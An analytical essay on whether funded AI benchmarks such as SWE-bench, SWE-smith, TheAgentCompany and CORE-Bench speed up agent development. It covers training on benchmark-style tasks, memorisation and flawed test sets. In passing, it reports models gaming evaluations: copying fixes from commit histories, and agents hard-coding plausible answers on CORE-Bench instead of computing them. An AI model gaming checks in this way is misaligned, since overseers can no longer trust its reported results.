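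ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, is the usual example of a benchmark that changed its field. Its competition, which ran from 2010 to 2017 according to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), became a showcase for deep learning after the neural network AlexNet won in 2012. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says that deep learning carried a stigma until striking results on a test everyone understood began to change minds. He thinks that without such benchmarks it "may have been many more years" before the field accepted deep learning, if it ever did.

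Donoho would expect less of a delay in AI progress overall. He argues that if AlexNet had not entered, another method could have produced the same jump in scores and attracted the same wave of investment. The two views are compatible, since Wilson is talking about one method and Donoho about the whole field. Both think the benchmark result persuaded people, which is how critics say agent benchmarks attract investment. There is much better evidence that ImageNet drew investment than that METR's graph did, because companies hired deep learning researchers by the thousand after the ImageNet result, though cheaper computing also made the method more attractive in those years.

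### Most benchmarks are not ImageNet

Famous benchmarks are atypical. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, collected data on 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing. Many never came into wide use, and a large fraction quickly approached saturation. Scores on different tasks rose in unforeseen bursts.

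The low rate of adoption counts against the charge of acceleration, because a benchmark that developers ignore gives them no target. Whatever effect a portfolio such as Open Philanthropy's had probably came mostly from one or two benchmarks, just as much of TREC's influence came from a few tracks. After studying what popular benchmarks had in common, Ott and colleagues recommended that new ones be versatile, broad and useful in the real world. Open Philanthropy also wanted realistic tasks, for the sake of measurement, so it was choosing designs that were more likely than most to be widely adopted. The sudden bursts support the funder's worry in 2023 that scores might jump too fast to give warning.

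Rising scores do not prove that a field is advancing. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that machine learning should value ideas above leaderboard gains, reviews evidence that rankings often depend on which test set researchers happen to choose, and that random variation between training runs can be larger than the reported improvement. The evidence of progress is stronger for TREC. Rowe and colleagues cite a 1997 study that ran each year's systems on the original 1992 collection and found that most had improved significantly, including one, SMART, that had improved by 20% to 25% a year. Easier tests therefore cannot explain the gains, but the systems might have improved without TREC.

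To isolate a benchmark's effect, researchers would need a set of similar problems, some with a shared test and some without, and a measure of progress that doesn't depend on the test. Nobody has run such a comparison. Organisers tend to build tests where they expect progress or where someone will pay for it, rather than choosing problems at random. Ott and colleagues tracked only tasks that already had benchmarks, and Donoho, like Koch and Peterson, started from a field that had succeeded. The TREC study did define a scenario without the benchmark, but it relied on the programme's users to imagine what would have happened.

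### Scattered researchers and private test suites

In 1990 a handful of companies and universities worked on text retrieval, and their results were hard to compare. TREC gave them large collections that none of them had reason to build alone, and a way to tell which techniques worked. A public agent benchmark offers much less to a leading AI company, which has large private test suites and records of how customers use its products. It is more like the search firms of the early 2000s, which had outgrown TREC's collections.

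The comparison with search firms has limits. OpenAI cleaned up SWE-bench when it could have relied on private tests alone, and developers advertise their scores on public benchmarks, which they cannot do convincingly with secret ones. Universities, start-ups and makers of open models have fewer tests of their own, so if Liberman is right that common tasks mainly lower barriers to entry, public benchmarks should help them more than the leading developers. That might let them catch up sooner, and the competition could push the leaders to move faster, but the direct effect on when the most powerful systems arrive would be smaller than TREC's effect on its field.

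The record of earlier shared benchmarks is probably a better guide to cyberattack and laboratory biology, the subjects of much of Open Philanthropy's spending, than to programming. In those two fields, a shared test could do more to organise research, whether by speeding it up or by drawing researchers from other problems.

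## Experiments on training against benchmark-like tasks

The histories of speech recognition, text retrieval and image recognition cannot show how much of the progress came from shared tests and how much from money and faster computers. Programming agents can be studied more closely, because several teams have used SWE-bench's method for making test tasks to make training tasks, and have measured a model's performance before and after training on them.

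### Why automatic checking helps training

Jason Wei, an AI researcher, explains the appeal of such tasks in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). Some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve, but checking a finished grid is trivial. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a new diet in one sentence, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years.

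In reinforcement learning a model needs a judgement on every attempt, so Wei treats the ability to check solutions as equivalent to the ability to build a training environment. His "verifier's law" is that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easy its solutions are to check. He lists five helpful properties:

- everyone agrees what a good solution is;
- checking one solution takes seconds;
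- a computer can check many solutions at once;
- the result of the check closely tracks the real quality of the solution;
- the check can rank solutions from worse to better.

A SWE-bench task has most of these properties. It is weakest on the fourth, since the tests reject some correct fixes and accept some that maintainers would reject. The tests give no partial credit, but a developer can partly make up for this by averaging pass-or-fail results over many tasks to get a continuous score. The slow, expensively graded benchmarks that Open Philanthropy was willing to accept in 2023 would lack the second and third properties.

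Wei also notes that work done in advance can make a task easier to check. Once somebody has written the answer key for a mathematics problem or the test cases for a program, checking is quick. Benchmark builders do this work, and benchmark grants pay for it. After they publish the tasks and the scoring script, a developer can train on them without having to write the answers or tests first.

As evidence, Wei observes that most AI benchmarks have been easy to check and that AI has so far solved them. But he also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so there are few hard-to-check benchmarks to compare. He gives no measurements to support the word "proportional".

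Shunyu Yao, whom *The Second Half of AI* identifies as an OpenAI researcher, went further in *The Second Half*. He wrote that reinforcement learning had finally begun to generalise, so that a single recipe could handle software engineering, creative writing, olympiad mathematics and control of a mouse and keyboard. From then on, he argued, "evaluation becomes more important than training". If a developer can train a model on nearly anything it can define and score, well-made tasks become one of the scarcer inputs. Critics of benchmark funding can cite his argument as support from inside a leading company.

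Lambert, who teaches a course on training language models, writes in his slides that benchmark numbers guide every training decision in the course, including what mix of data to use and which version to release. He also says popular benchmarks reflect the training goals of their era, which suggests that developers' goals and benchmarks influence each other.

### How to make 50,000 tasks by breaking working code

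SWE-bench uses bugs that programmers have already fixed. Few pull requests qualify, and somebody has to reconstruct each project as it stood before each fix. In *SWE-smith*, John Yang and colleagues, several of whom had built SWE-bench, instead set up one working copy of each project and then deliberately introduced bugs into it.

1. **Choosing projects.** They started from the 5,000 most downloaded Python packages and dropped the less popular ones, along with all 12 projects used in SWE-bench. They ended up with 128 projects.
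2. **Installing them.** An agent installed each project and ran its existing tests, taking at most 100 steps. A researcher then spent about seven minutes per project extracting the correct instructions, and checked that more than 80% of the tests passed.
3. **Adding bugs.** A language model inserted errors into functions, rewrote functions from their descriptions or undid old pull requests. A separate program made mechanical changes, such as deleting a loop or swapping an operator. The team also combined small bugs into larger ones.
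4. **Testing the bugs.** They ran each project's tests again and kept a bug only if it made at least one passing test fail. About half of the candidates qualified. They discarded any bug that made the tests run for more than two minutes.
5. **Writing the report.** A language model received the bug, one failing test and the error output, and wrote an issue in the style of a GitHub user.

Each resulting task has the same parts as a SWE-bench task. Creating all 50,137 cost $1,360 and took one researcher about 20 hours. The $1,360 covers issue texts for only 10,000 of the tasks. Issue texts for the rest, at about 2.5 cents each, would add roughly $1,000.

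To collect solutions for training, the team then ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 8,686 of the tasks, and it succeeded in 36% of 17,906 attempts. They discarded the failed attempts. They kept at most three solutions per task, because too many solutions to easy tasks had made trained models worse. This left 5,016 recorded solutions, each containing the model's reasoning, commands and edits at every step.

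Finally, they trained Qwen 2.5 Coder, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that anyone can download, to reproduce these records. The version they used has 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 6.8% to 40.2%, then the best result for an openly available model making a single attempt at each task. The team, which thanks Open Philanthropy and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz among its funders, released the tasks, tools, recorded solutions and trained model.

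### Four experiments compared

Another team made 2,438 tasks for *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* by running SWE-bench's own extraction and validation scripts on new projects. This took about 200 hours of human work.

Most merged fixes come without tests, so in *SWE-Dev*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) had one language model describe how the repaired software should behave and another turn the description into tests. From 26,000 issues they obtained 2,097 tests that failed on the old code and passed on the repaired code.

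Scale-SWE, the project behind *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*, automated nearly all the work of turning pull requests into tasks. One agent installed the software, a second wrote tests and a third wrote the problem description. The researchers began with six million pull requests and finished with 100,000 tasks. Four doctoral students checked a random 100 and judged 94 of them sound.

The table gives scores on SWE-bench Verified. All four models have 30 or 32 billion parameters.

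| Experiment | Tasks collected | Model whose solutions it imitated | Recorded solutions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 2,438 | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 491 | 7.0% | 20.6% |
| SWE-Dev | 38,000 (some with tests) | DeepSeek-V3 | 17,000 unchecked, 2,300 that passed tests | about 7% | 36.6% |
| SWE-smith | 50,137 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5,016 | 6.8% | 40.2% |
| Scale-SWE | 100,000 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71,498 | 22.0% | 64.0% |

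The rows suggest that training on more tasks makes better agents, but the starting models, scaffolds and imitated models also changed. Some of SWE-Dev's gain came from giving the agent more turns rather than from training. It scored 34.0% before Wang and colleagues let it take 45 more turns per task.

Scale-SWE makes a fairer comparison by running the older task sets through its own pipeline, with the same starting model and the same source of solutions. The model reached 54.8% with SWE-Gym's tasks, 54.6% with SWE-smith's and 64.0% with Scale-SWE's. SWE-Gym's 2,438 tasks therefore produced a gain of 32.8 points, and Scale-SWE's set, forty times as large, produced 9.2 points more. In 2024, SWE-Gym's tasks had taken an older model only to 20.6%. Most of the difference between 20.6% and 54.8% must come from the better starting model, the better solutions it imitated and the larger number of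 attempts.

The Scale-SWE team concluded that tasks from real projects are better training material than artificial bugs. That is plausible, but each team's data tends to do well in its own comparison. When the SWE-smith researchers trained on 500 solutions, about as many as SWE-Gym had used, their model scored 28.2%, roughly eight points above SWE-Gym's, though it also used a different scaffold.

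The automatic checks accounted for only part of the gain from training. Wang and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 13.6% and trained it further on 900 solutions from a much stronger model. It reached 15.9% with solutions that had passed the tests and 14.7% with randomly chosen, unchecked ones, so the checks added about one percentage point. Imitating the stronger model helped even when nobody had confirmed that its answers were right. Checking helped more as the number of verified solutions grew, and with 2,000 of them the model reached 18.0%.

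The SWE-Gym researchers also used the checks to train a second model to predict whether an attempt would pass. They had the agent try each task 16 times and submitted the attempt the second model rated most likely to pass. This raised the score from 20.6% to 32.0% without changing the agent. At least one of the 16 attempts was correct on 42.8% of the tasks, so a more accurate second model would have raised the score further.

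In all of these experiments, the trained model imitated a better one and scored lower than it did. In the same scaffold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 58.2% and its imitator scored 40.2%. DeepSeek-V3.2 has a reported score of 73.1%, and the model that imitated it scored 64.0%. The experiments spread an existing ability to smaller models that anyone can use, but they do not show that the tasks would have improved the best model.

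Attempts to improve models by training them on their own solutions went poorly. In SWE-Gym, adding 868 of the trained model's own successful solutions to the 491 from a stronger model lowered its score on an easier set of SWE-bench tasks from 15.3% to 8.7%. With a scaffold that led the agent through fixed stages, two rounds of self-training raised a small model's score from 7% to 10%, but a larger model's only from 19.0% to 19.7%. The paper suggests that self-training may need more advanced methods or a stronger starting model.

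Leading developers have both, and their large-scale use of reinforcement learning on automatically scored tasks suggests the approach works for them. But academic experiments in imitation are a poor guide to how much they gain, or to how much of that gain depends on tasks other people published.

### Whether the gains carry over to other work

SWE-Gym, SWE-smith and Scale-SWE all kept SWE-bench's test projects out of the training data for their main models, which still improved on those projects. More varied training data also helped: when SWE-smith drew 700 solutions from 4, 25, 50 or 100 projects, the score rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of projects. Training on artificial bugs also helped a model fix real ones. A small model trained on mechanically inserted bugs scored 8.6% on SWE-bench Verified, and one trained on reversed pull requests scored 9.2%, a difference well within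 the margin of error.

Training on tasks from the same project helped more. The SWE-smith team made training tasks from a version of SymPy, a symbolic mathematics library included in SWE-bench, from just before 2022, and tested on 22 later SymPy tasks. A small model trained on 700 SymPy solutions solved 21.2% of them, compared with 13.6% for one trained on 700 solutions from 100 projects. Extra SymPy training raised the team's 32-billion-parameter model from 33.3% to 42.4%. Both SymPy-trained models did only slightly worse on other projects. Each gain amounts to only about two more tasks solved, so the result is suggestive at best.

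Models scored consistently lower on SWE-Gym's tasks than on SWE-bench's, even though the format is identical. The SWE-Gym team thought that models and scaffolds had become fitted to SWE-bench and that SWE-Gym's tasks were harder. The human fixes in SWE-Gym change 70 lines on average, compared with 33 in SWE-bench.

The SWE-smith model also learned a competent routine but not when to abandon it. In more than a quarter of its attempts, it repeated the same kind of action at least ten times in a row, usually scrolling through a file when it should have searched. Claude did this in fewer than 4% of attempts. Attempts with such a run of repetitions failed 89% of the time.

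These tests all involve programming, and the headline results come from repairing Python code. They don't show whether a model trained to fix bugs also gets better at accounting, planning research or breaking into a network. Yao's remark about generalisation doesn't settle this, because he was describing one training method that works on many kinds of task, whereas the question here is whether training on one kind improves the others. Wei expects a "jagged edge", with AI much smarter at tasks that are easy to check, which would be odd if gains on one kind of task carried over freely to others.

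The charge against safety funders depends heavily on how far the gains from training spread to other tasks. If they stay close to the practised task, a published benchmark speeds up one kind of skill, and a funder can limit the harm by choosing subjects that developers have little reason to practise. If they spread widely, the subject matters much less, and even a narrow test of cyberattack could help improve general agents. An experiment could test this by measuring a model on office work and hacking before and after training it on bug fixes.

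For some problems, it doesn't matter whether a system's gains transfer to other tasks. Wei describes AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes many solutions to a single problem, scores them and refines the best. One problem was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven smaller ones. This problem had no known answer, so a solution was valuable in itself, and the usual objection to a system practising on the problem it is tested on didn't apply. The same would be true of a benchmark made of unsolved research problems with automatic checks, because raising the score would mean solving those problems.

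### SWE-bench Pro and the case for withheld tasks

A developer's score can rise because its model is more skilled or because the model has seen the answers. OpenAI found that its own GPT-5.2 had seen answers to SWE-bench Verified, where it solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One came from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The task's hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the task description did not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added such a setting around version 4.1.

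OpenAI therefore recommended SWE-bench Pro in February 2026. Its tasks are longer and come from both public and private codebases. When OpenAI tested whether models had memorized answers, it found fewer and milder cases than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model could recite a complete fix. The benchmark dates from September 2025, and leading models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

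That rise is hard to interpret because OpenAI, after auditing those tasks, estimated that about 30% of them are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 as possibly faulty. Investigator agents with access to the code examined each flagged task, and a researcher then judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of all the tasks). Five experienced engineers separately reviewed every flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation.

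The best model scored higher than the audit suggests it should have. About 30 of the 200 flawed tasks had tests that were too lenient, so a model could pass them with an incomplete fix. The other 170 had overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading descriptions, any of which can make a correct solution fail. That leaves 561 tasks that a good programmer should be able to pass, but a score of 80.3% means about 587. The best model must therefore have passed at least 26 or so of the 170 tasks the audit judged unfair. It may have guessed what the maintainers wanted or seen the fixes in training, or the audit may have been too harsh.

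The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record past changes.

A withheld test set could separate skill from exposure to the public tasks, since exposure should raise only the public score. OpenAI's 57-point gain over eight months was measured only on the public tasks, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from skill.

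Withholding tasks stops a developer from training on the answers and makes it harder to adjust a scaffold until a particular task passes, but developers can still make similar tasks and train on those. SWE-smith's main model never trained on SWE-bench's projects, yet its score rose by 33 points, because the format was public and Python code was plentiful. The SymPy experiment suggests that a developer who also knows which projects a hidden test uses can gain a few more points by practising on them. Drawing the test's tasks from private codebases prevents that practice, but developers can still get the larger gain by training on similar tasks from other projects.

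The two sides of the dispute should therefore value withheld tests differently. Withholding test tasks stops an agent from memorising the answers, which would raise its score without making it more capable and so make the benchmark less reliable as a warning. But developers can still train the agent on similar tasks, which does make it more capable. So withholding tests works well against misleading scores but does little to prevent acceleration.

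Withholding tasks also makes errors harder to find. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a separate audit of the whole set by someone outside the project, who judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. The auditor reported the problem to the benchmark's makers and got no reply. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, reran the benchmark with its own setup, reproduced the scores OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4, and found and fixed faults in the software for running the tests. Outsiders could not run these checks on hidden tasks and would have to take the makers' word about any faults. If the makers produced the hidden tasks in the same automatic way, a similar share is probably faulty.

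OpenAI now favours tests that experts write from scratch and keep private. In GDPval, its benchmark of professional work, specialists write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the results. OpenAI calls this approach resource-intensive but increasingly necessary. Such tests would also make poor training material by Wei's criteria, since no reviewer can grade thousands of attempts in seconds. The remaining problem is that a developer that writes, runs and grades its own test has an interest in the result, which makes the result harder to trust. The developer could address this by publishing a representative sample of the tasks and letting an independent auditor inspect the rest.

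### What it costs, and whether a funded benchmark was needed

SWE-smith's tasks cost $1,360. The team limited Claude to $2 of computing per attempt, so its 17,906 attempts cost at most about $36,000. The data behind a 33-point gain cost less than $40,000, excluding salaries and the computing power for the training itself. Open Philanthropy spent more than 600 times as much, $25 million, on benchmarks.

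This supports the funder's position, because any company that wanted such tasks could easily afford to make them. But the cost of an academic imitation-learning experiment is only a lower bound on what a leading developer would spend, since large-scale reinforcement learning needs far more attempts.

Most of what this training required existed before safety funders arrived. By 2021, researchers had published programming puzzles with automatic tests, including APPS, a collection of 10,000 with half set aside for training. GitHub held millions of real fixes, and SWE-bench, which predates Open Philanthropy's request, supplied the method for turning them into tasks set in whole codebases. Its scripts saved the SWE-Gym team work, and the other teams adopted its format. It is unknown how long the teams would have taken to devise their own versions, but the hours they report suggest months rather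 than years.

Developers could also train coding models without that format. *SWE-smith* lists a 70-billion-parameter model that was rewarded for writing fixes that resembled the human one, without running tests. It scored 41.0% on SWE-bench Verified, slightly above SWE-smith's own model, though it was more than twice the size and used a different scaffold. By 2025, before Scale-SWE existed, Alibaba had produced a coding model of the same size as Scale-SWE's that scored 51.6%.

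These experiments confirm one part of the critics' argument, that a benchmark's recipe can produce training tasks and that training on them makes an agent better at similar work. They cannot show that a funded benchmark was necessary, because no team compared a field that had a public benchmark with one that did not. Funded benchmarks are also least likely to have a large effect in programming, because programmers write tests as part of their ordinary work and put them online for free. Laboratory biology has no such supply of millions of ready-made checks, so a funder who pays experts to write some provides something a developer would otherwise have to buy.

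## Case histories of funded benchmarks of everyday work

By the summer of 2024, the charge that benchmarks speed up agents had become a complaint about particular grants. In July, a critic pointed out online that at least two of the recipients were professors who build agents.

Open Philanthropy awarded Princeton University about $1 million for a test of software engineering agents. Karthik Narasimhan, a co-author of SWE-bench, led the project. His LinkedIn profile listed his goal as building intelligent agents. Open Philanthropy awarded Carnegie Mellon University about half as much for a test of the web-based work that software engineers, managers and accountants do. Graham Neubig, who led the Carnegie Mellon project, co-founded All Hands AI, whose main product was OpenDevin, an open-source agent that writes software.

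The funder had expected the objection. At the 2023 launch webinar, Max Nadeau of Open Philanthropy accepted that benchmark builders would put some effort into developing a capable agent, because they need one to show what existing models can do. He expected them to put most of their effort into measurement.

One commenter on the complaint partly defended the grants, arguing that a funder can reasonably pay someone who does both useful and harmful work to do more of the useful kind. In the commenter's view, a benchmark is unusually easy to inspect, so the funder can tell whether the recipient did the job, which eases the usual worry that the money ends up subsidising the harmful work. The commenter also expected developers to use the benchmark as a target mostly in place of others of similar quality, but thought it would more often give everyone else new information. The commenter was still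 mildly sceptical of the two grants, mainly because they suspected that most such projects turn out underwhelming.

The case for distinguishing a benchmark's value to outsiders from its value to developers is strongest where developers already have good private tests, because a public test is then of little use to them but very useful to outsiders. If a new benchmark merely replaces an equally good one as a target, outsiders could presumably have read the scores on the old one too. Benchmarks differ in how far developers already had good private tests, whether developers aimed at the benchmark or trained on it, and whether it would have existed without safety funders' money.

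### SWE-bench

The Princeton grant cannot have produced SWE-bench, which Jimenez and colleagues published in October 2023, seven months before the award. The same lab's agent, SWE-agent, also predates the award, since the team announced its score in March 2024.

Open Philanthropy's name appears in later papers. *SWE-bench Multimodal* (2024) extends SWE-bench to 619 tasks from JavaScript projects, with issues that include images. *CodeClash* (2025) tests how well models pursue a goal by writing code, instead of giving them a set task as SWE-bench does. The table lists the funders that each team thanks.

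| Work | Published | What it is | Funders thanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, by Jimenez and colleagues | October 2023 | Benchmark | National Science Foundation, Oracle |
| SWE-agent, by Yang and colleagues | May 2024 | Agent | National Science Foundation, Oracle |
| *SWE-bench Multimodal* | October 2024 | Benchmark | Open Philanthropy, Oracle, National Science Foundation |
| *SWE-smith* | April 2025 | Training tasks | Open Philanthropy, Andreessen Horowitz, Office of Naval Research, National Science Foundation |
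| *CodeClash* | November 2025 | Benchmark | Laude Institute, Andreessen Horowitz, Open Philanthropy |

None of the teams says which Open Philanthropy grant it used. The SWE-smith and CodeClash teams thank Narasimhan for discussions, so he is probably not an author, and they may have used different Open Philanthropy money.

SWE-smith is meant to improve agents, which the 2023 request did not allow as a project's main purpose. If Open Philanthropy's money directly sped up programming agents, it most likely did so through SWE-smith. But the tasks were cheap to make and a venture capital firm also funded the work, so it could probably have gone ahead without a safety funder.

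Scores on the original benchmark rose quickly. Claude 2 solved 1.96% of the tasks in October 2023. In the same simple set-up, Anthropic's later Claude 3 Opus solved 3.79% and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.31%. GPT-4 Turbo working inside SWE-agent then solved 12.47%. By September 2024 agents had passed 30%, according to the paper on another Princeton benchmark, *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024).

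From August 2024 attention moved to SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI made it with the SWE-bench team because some of the original tasks had overly specific tests, vague descriptions or complicated installation, as *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) explains. Scores on this cleaned-up subset are not comparable with earlier ones. In July 2025 the SWE-bench team reported 65% on it with mini-SWE-agent, a 100-line Python scaffold. The best score had reached 80.9% by February 2026, when OpenAI published its audit and stopped reporting results.

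In 2024 a well-designed public scaffold raised one model's score more than ninefold. A year later a tiny scaffold was enough to score 65%, so most of the ability must have been in the model. Academics had done much of the earlier work in the open, but the later gains came from companies' private training. Outsiders cannot tell how much of that training used SWE-bench or similar tasks.

Developers clearly treated the benchmark as a target, and its makers wanted them to. Jimenez and colleagues hoped it would help shape the "future development and usage" of language models. They also released a version with 300 tasks that were more self-contained, because the low first scores might discourage people from trying. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it cited the model's leading SWE-bench score as evidence that it was the best coding model in the world. On the SWE-bench website,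 the team thanks supporters including OpenAI, Anthropic, Open Philanthropy, Andreessen Horowitz and two cloud computing companies.

Some of this attention produced skill that was of little use outside SWE-bench. *SWE-bench Multimodal* tried to run several existing SWE-bench systems on JavaScript and found that they were built around Python. One system, Agentless, solved none of the development tasks, even when its Python code reader was replaced with a standard JavaScript one. Using a custom reader that took 15 hours to write, it solved 3.1% of the test tasks with GPT-4o and 6.2% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The paper left out another system, AutoCodeRover, because it relied on Python and on prior knowledge of the particular projects in SWE-bench. SWE-agent, which gives the model general tools and lets it decide what to do, solved about 12% with either model.

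Efforts to raise SWE-bench scores therefore produced both narrow systems whose performance collapsed on another programming language and a general interface that carried over. Only general improvements like the interface could have brought capable agents closer.

The evidence on training is also strongest for this benchmark. Jimenez and colleagues released training data with it and used the data to train two models, but neither solved more than 0.7% of the tasks in the main test. Later teams did far better by training on tasks in the same format. Companies also trained on some of the benchmark's public answers, probably unintentionally.

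SWE-bench fits the critics' account of how benchmarks speed up agents better than any other case, but it has the weakest connection to safety funders, who paid for neither the original benchmark nor the agent that first raised its scores. The charge against them would have to rest on the later projects, and by then developers had private tests and a strong commercial reason to improve at programming.

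### TheAgentCompany and OpenHands

Neubig's grant probably led to *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of ordinary office work set in a simulated software company. The paper acknowledges a grant from Open Philanthropy without identifying it, but Neubig is the senior author and the tasks match the stated purpose of his grant.

The imaginary company has four internal websites, for code, shared documents, project management and chat. Language models play its employees, so an agent can message a colleague for information that the task description leaves out. The agent gets a browser, a code editor and a terminal. The 175 tasks cover software engineering, project management, data science, administration, human resources and finance. In one task, the agent has to download a database project, build it and start a server. In a finance task, it has to find the right finance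 director and ask him to clear up some ambiguities.

Each task has several checkpoints worth a number of points, most of them scored by a short program and the rest by a language model. An agent that passes every checkpoint has completed the task. The partial score is

*S* = 0.5 × (points earned ÷ points available) + 0.5 × *F*

where *F* is 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it did not. An agent that earns half the points therefore scores 25%. This is close to the gradual scoring that Open Philanthropy had asked for in 2023.

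Like the funder, Xu and colleagues blamed disagreement about AI's abilities partly on a lack of objective benchmarks. To choose a subject by economic value, they multiplied the number of workers in each occupation in a US government database by the median salary, then dropped jobs that need physical labour. They settled on a software company because it employs people from several of the most valuable occupations. This is a sound way to make scores matter to economists and policymakers, but a company would use the same method to decide which jobs to automate first.

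With an earlier version of Xu and colleagues' agent, the best model completed 24.0% of the tasks. With a newer version, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 30.3%, had a partial score of 39.3%, and cost more than $4 per task. The researchers did not have the resources to test human professionals, so it is unclear how far 30% falls short of what an employee would manage.

The agent was OpenHands, formerly OpenDevin. According to *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Agent Frameworks on Code-centric Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), it is an open-source platform, developed by academics and companies, that lets a general agent pass parts of a task to specialists, such as one that browses the web. Neubig and Frank Xu, the first author of TheAgentCompany, both co-wrote *OpenHands* (2024). The critic had complained about this overlap. Xu and colleagues recorded where OpenHands failed. For example,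 it often could not close a welcome pop-up on the document site, because it read web pages as text. They also compared it with a rival agent, OWL RolePlay. With GPT-4o, OpenHands completed 8.6% of the tasks and OWL RolePlay completed 4.0%. The overlap gave Neubig's company a free report on its product's weaknesses and a favourable comparison, although its competitors could read the same paper.

However, the money does not seem to have gone mainly into the agent, since Xu and colleagues used OpenHands without modifying it. Twenty students, engineers and managers spent about 3,000 hours over two months on the tasks, some of which took more than ten hours each to design and check. Nadeau had predicted this division of effort.

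Xu and colleagues also found that models did better at software engineering than at administration and finance, although many people would find the office tasks easier. They suggested that developers had concentrated on programming partly because of well-known benchmarks such as SWE-bench. If they are right, benchmarks do steer developers, as critics claim. But the researchers gave a second reason, that code is public while companies keep their administrative and financial records private. Their results cannot show how much each reason contributed. Commercial demand for programming tools is another possible cause.

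TheAgentCompany is a public simulation of an office. If a lack of data held agents back at office work, the simulation could have helped developers more than another programming test would. Anyone can download it, reset it and score an agent's attempts automatically, as training requires. But training a model takes thousands of tasks, and TheAgentCompany has only 175 long ones, so developers can do little more with it than test a model.

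Other researchers did build on Xu and colleagues' benchmark. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) uses the same simulated company to test agents that have a very large set of tools. This does not show that a leading developer ever tried to raise its scores on the original benchmark. The scores Xu and colleagues published also leave plenty of room for improvement, whereas a benchmark that developers compete on usually saturates quickly.

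A benchmark of office work would probably have appeared without safety funding. Xu and colleagues borrowed their approach to hosting websites from WebArena, whose first author, Shuyan Zhou, also worked on TheAgentCompany. They list several other recent benchmarks of workplace software and customer service. *AgentBench* (2023), which tested 27 models in eight settings, came out three months before Open Philanthropy's request. But none of these combined different office roles with simulated colleagues and long tasks, and few academic groups can get 3,000 hours of skilled work without a grant. Safety funding probably produced a better measurement of office work than would otherwise have existed in 2024, but there is little sign that it also produced better office agents.

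### CORE-Bench and the Princeton group

A third grant, from Open Philanthropy, went to Princeton for a benchmark of AI research and development. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan led the project, and his group is known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. The group published CORE-Bench in September 2024, but that may not be the benchmark the grant paid for.

The evidence for that is weak. Siegel and colleagues thank a Princeton computing centre and OpenAI for computing support and do not mention Open Philanthropy. CORE-Bench also covers much more than AI research, since its 90 papers come from computer science, medicine and social science. Safety money did pay for later work by the same group, Princeton's SAgE team. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) thank Open Philanthropy for funding HAL, the standard system on which the team now runs CORE-Bench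 and eight other benchmarks. The team lists Coefficient Giving among its funders.

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can rerun the analysis in a published paper, using the original code and data. This is routine work, but even human experts often fail at it. Siegel and colleagues turned each paper into three tasks. In the easiest, the agent receives the output of a successful run and only has to find the right numbers. In the hardest, it gets the code and a file of instructions. It must install the software, work out which command to run, and answer questions such as what accuracy a model reached after ten rounds of training. The researchers reproduced each paper three times to account for results that vary from run to run.

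AutoGPT, using GPT-4o, solved 6.7% of the hardest tasks. The researchers then spent a few days adapting it specifically to the test. They added a program that checked the format of the answer file, and instructions, such as one to plan which software to install before running anything. The adapted version, CORE-Agent, solved 21.5%.

CORE-Bench was saturated within two years. Princeton's SAgE team reports on the *HAL* website that Claude Opus 4.5 did much better in a scaffold based on Claude Code than in CORE-Agent, especially after the team corrected some grading errors by hand. The team has declared CORE-Bench solved, and *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) uses it as its case study.

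Siegel and colleagues hoped CORE-Bench would "spur the development of future research agents", which is what critics of benchmarks fear. In 2025 CORE-Agent, which was built for the benchmark, still beat a general scaffold in nine of twelve comparisons. Then a programming product that Anthropic had developed for paying customers beat CORE-Agent decisively. This suggests that agents solved the benchmark through general progress in programming, and that nobody needed to aim at it. The evidence is not conclusive, because Anthropic does not publish everything it trains its models on.

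Siegel and colleagues set aside half of CORE-Bench's papers for developers to train agents on. They drew the papers from a site with more than 5,000 similar packages of code and data, but the site includes only packages that somebody has already made run. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) criticises CORE-Bench for this bias towards projects that already reproduce. An agent trained on these packages would get little experience of the broken ones that take up researchers' time.

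The leaderboard raises a separate concern because it could help people build agents. Kapoor and colleagues ran agents 21,730 times, with nine models, for about $40,000, and they plan to develop stronger scaffolds. They also published the records of every run, and developers can train a model on the successful ones. Leading companies have better records from their own models, so the benefit would go mostly to smaller groups. The records also helped with measurement by showing something the scores alone would have missed, that some agents on CORE-Bench and one other benchmark had written plausible answers directly into their code instead of computing them.

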